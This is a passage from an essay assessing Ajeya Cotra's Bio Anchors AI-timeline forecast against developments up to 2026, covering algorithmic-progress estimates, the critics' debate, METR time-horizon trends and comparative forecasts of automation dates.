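But the comparison sets Cotra's growth rates for the years after 2025 against measurements from before 2025. She assumed that training budgets would rise from $1 million in 2020 to $1 billion in 2025, or fourfold a year. Combined with cheaper chips, that implies physical compute growing 5.3-fold a year, slightly faster than it actually grew. On the simplified version of her assumptions, the largest run of 2025 would use 4 × 10^26 FLOP, the same order of magnitude as Grok 3. When a reader on Astral Codex Ten suggested that nobody could have foreseen the investment that followed ChatGPT, Alexander replied that Cotra had predicted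 the size of the top model of 2025 almost exactly. If anything, her budget was too high, since Epoch AI put the cost of training GPT-4.5 at about $400 million. Her forecast of physical compute will be too low only if growth after 2025 continues at roughly the earlier pace.

She did much better here than the forecasters in a large 2022 tournament on existential risks. Even their typical upper estimate for the most expensive training run of 2025 was about $70 million, although GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train in 2022.

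Cotra's limit on algorithmic progress, a less noticed input, also made the forecast date later. She assumed that algorithms could only ever improve on their 2020 level by about a hundredfold for the short-horizon anchor, a thousandfold for the medium-horizon anchor and a hundred-thousandfold for the evolution anchor. At a threefold improvement each year, algorithms would reach the first limit in just over four years and the second in just over six, or by 2026.

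The medium-horizon anchor shows how much the ceiling on algorithmic progress matters. Its central estimate is 3 × 10^34 FLOP, and the maximum thousandfold gain lowers it to 3 × 10^31. At Cotra's original pace, algorithms reach the ceiling in 2040, and on her forecasts for budgets and chips, a developer can afford 3 × 10^31 FLOP around 2044. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, algorithms reach the ceiling in 2026, but the developer still can't afford that much computing until about 2044. Removing the ceiling as well brings the date forward to about 2032. Alexander says that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to present expectations, which is right only if the correction also removes the ceiling.

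### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of algorithmic progress still differ a great deal, and small differences in the yearly rate compound quickly:

| Estimate | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption, as Alexander rounds it | 1.3 | 5 |
| Crox's conservative scenario | 1.5 | 11 |
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition to 2019 | 1.7 | 23 |
| Davidson's description of the pace in 2023 | 2 | 64 |
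| Erdil and Besiroglu, image recognition, 2022 | 2.5 | 256 |
| Epoch AI | 3 | 729 |

The second and last rows differ by a factor of 64. Physical compute growing fivefold a year would take two and a half years to increase that much.

Part of the spread comes from what each study measured. Hernandez and Brown measured how little computing power later networks needed to match AlexNet. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, later research found that the measured pace can be ten times as fast on a hard task as on an easy one, because researchers have already found most of the ways to save computing power on the easy one. The chess experiments of 2021 had shown the same thing. Cotra, by contrast, lowered the rate because she expected slower progress on a transformative task than on a narrow benchmark, since researchers could not optimise for it directly.

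Some also doubt that a single multiplier can describe algorithmic progress. David Schneider-Joseph, who advised Crox, pointed out that transformers beat older designs at large scale but do worse at small scale, so the gain depends on the amount of compute used. Other improvements, such as careful tuning, may help one model without carrying over to the next. Critics of Epoch AI's method argue that it counts more efficient ways of running existing models as better ways of building new ones, and Crox allowed for this by using a factor of 1.5 a year in his conservative scenario. He also thought that training models to reason might have raised the rate to a factor of 10 a year or more.

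### The argument of 2026

Alexander concluded that Cotra's framework had worked but one of its inputs had been wrong. Scaling still worked, and one could still express algorithmic improvements as a multiple of compute. He gave Yudkowsky credit for part of his argument. Yudkowsky had expected AI before the 2050s, either because deep learning would succeed sooner than Cotra thought or because somebody would find a better method, and the first possibility now looked likely.

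One critic replied that the use of compute at run time had changed. Since 2024, developers have trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so that a model gives better answers if it works for longer. Previously, developers had mainly used more compute by training bigger models. The critic estimated that GPT-5 used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier model in the series had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. The critic argued that progress had sped up anyway, and METR's figures support this, since the time horizon grew 60-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

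Alexander had already noticed a bend in the time horizons around 2024, but he thought its effect was too small to matter in a model that spans twelve orders of magnitude. Another participant in the discussion partly agreed, arguing that run-time reasoning had given the field about two years of progress at almost no cost. But the cost rises until it is cheaper to hire a person, so developers cannot keep scaling run-time reasoning as they scaled training. 80,000 Hours likewise lists as a finding of 2026 that this kind of scaling was not as big as people had believed.

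The disagreement is largely about how to classify reasoning. People who count it as a better algorithm can say that effective compute rose quickly, which the framework allows for, while people who count it as a new way of using compute can say that Cotra's model left it out. The first classification is legitimate, but if every invention counts as algorithmic progress, no invention can be evidence against the framework.

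The critic's deeper objection was to the anchors. Rough estimates often work because their errors partly cancel, but only when each guess has some connection to the facts. If an answer is the product of five such guesses, each typically wrong by a factor of two, the expected error is 2^√5, or about a factor of 4.7. Most of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from tiny worms, and the critic thought it obvious that the worms' total has no bearing on how hard it is to build AI. In the critic's view, including such a figure cast doubt on the process that produced the others.

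Alexander replied that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so the median hardly moves if one keeps only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. The arithmetic is right, but it supports the result and not the method, since it implies that the other anchors hardly affected the median.

He is less convincing when he uses METR's results to rule out the short-horizon anchor, arguing that systems already do tasks far longer than a few seconds and are still not general AI. METR measures how long a task takes a person, whereas Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience behind one piece of training feedback. She had noted that a program trained with a two-minute horizon could win 20-minute games. If models trained largely to predict the next word can do tasks that take people hours, short horizons look more promising.

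Yudkowsky wrote that his 2021 critique had proved clearly correct but had almost no effect on Open Philanthropy. He was right that 2052 would come to look too late, but wrong to suspect that models like GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. He gave no date of his own, so there is less of his forecast to check.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had largely determined Cotra's result. If she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, the reader argued, she would have changed another input to keep the date respectable. Alexander said that looking closely had made him less inclined to believe this, because she had only one usable study of algorithmic progress. The reader answered that in 2022, when Cotra moved her median to 2040, she changed about five things, and none of them was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. There had evidently been several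 reasonable ways to get an earlier date.

Kokotajlo recalls that when Cotra's spreadsheet appeared, he changed each input to the value he thought right and got a median of about 2030. The framework could therefore give the answer that many forecasters now prefer, but it did so for someone who already disagreed with Cotra about the compute required, which he considers by far the most important and most subjective input. He says that working with the model changed his intuitions, though he accepts that intuition still plays a central part in such forecasts.

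### Cotra's later forecasts

Cotra now works at METR and still makes forecasts, though over much shorter periods. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50 percent time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The record was then 4 hours 49 minutes. Within about two months, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her forecasts for software "already feel much too conservative". She had also underestimated AI companies' revenue in 2025, expecting about $17 billion when it came to about $30 billion, although she suspected that her baseline figure was too low.

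These errors are in the same direction as the one in 2020, but they are much easier to find and correct because the forecasts cover months and concern things that are measured. She still thought extreme outcomes were unlikely in 2026. According to a summary of her January post on Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10 percent chance of nearly full automation of AI research within the year and a 5 percent chance of AI that outperforms the best human experts.

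### What forecasters use instead of the brain

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, places itself in a line of work from Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg through Cotra and Davidson. Its model still uses effective compute, but the target no longer comes from biology. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the forecasters ask what length of task an AI must be able to do to replace programmers, and use METR's data to estimate the effective compute this would take.

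The simplest calculation uses the old formula with a new target. Suppose the best system can do 16-hour tasks in the spring of 2026. METR's measurements imply that the length of tasks AI systems can do has doubled about every four months since 2023 and about every seven months since 2019.

| Task length needed | Doublings | Four-month doubling | Seven-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | spring 2027 | early 2028 |
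| Three working months (500 hours) | 5.0 | late 2027 | early 2029 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | mid-2028 | spring 2030 |

As with a target based on the brain, a large error in this target changes the forecast date only modestly. This target has the advantage of being in the same units as the starting point, so forecasters don't have to convert synapses into FLOP.

The horizon depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's post puts the horizon on easily checked software tasks at about 20 times METR's figure, and possibly well over 100 times, up from an earlier expectation of about four times. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or 17 months at the faster pace. A forecaster therefore has to decide which tasks represent the job of a programmer or a researcher, much as Moravec had to decide which part of the brain represented the whole.

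Other forecasters try to measure directly how much AI speeds up research. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), one of its researchers has published a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model that gives a date for nearly full automation of AI research. But the speed-up is hard to measure. METR used to time developers on individual tasks, but many now have several AI agents working on different tasks at once, so the time spent on any one task is a poor measure of the speed-up.

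The dates from these methods have moved both later and earlier. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, partly because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. Three months later, in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. His median is for the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. The group's next update moved its dates slightly earlier again.

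| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI replaces programmers at a leading company | mid-2028 |
| Crox, 2025 | AI can do every economic task | about 2030 |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI can do every cognitive task | 2043 |
| Epoch AI, as discussed under Alexander's post | AI has automated the whole economy | 2040s |

Some of this spread arises because the forecasts use different milestones. Epoch AI's date is for actual automation, and Alexander says it is late partly because the last pieces of each job are hard to finish and partly because people are reluctant to hand work over. Crox's date requires only that AI could do the work within a year if somebody set it up, and Kokotajlo's is for a single occupation.

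Forecasters also disagree about the same milestone. Anthropic has predicted what it calls powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines that prediction precisely and gives it about a 6 percent chance.
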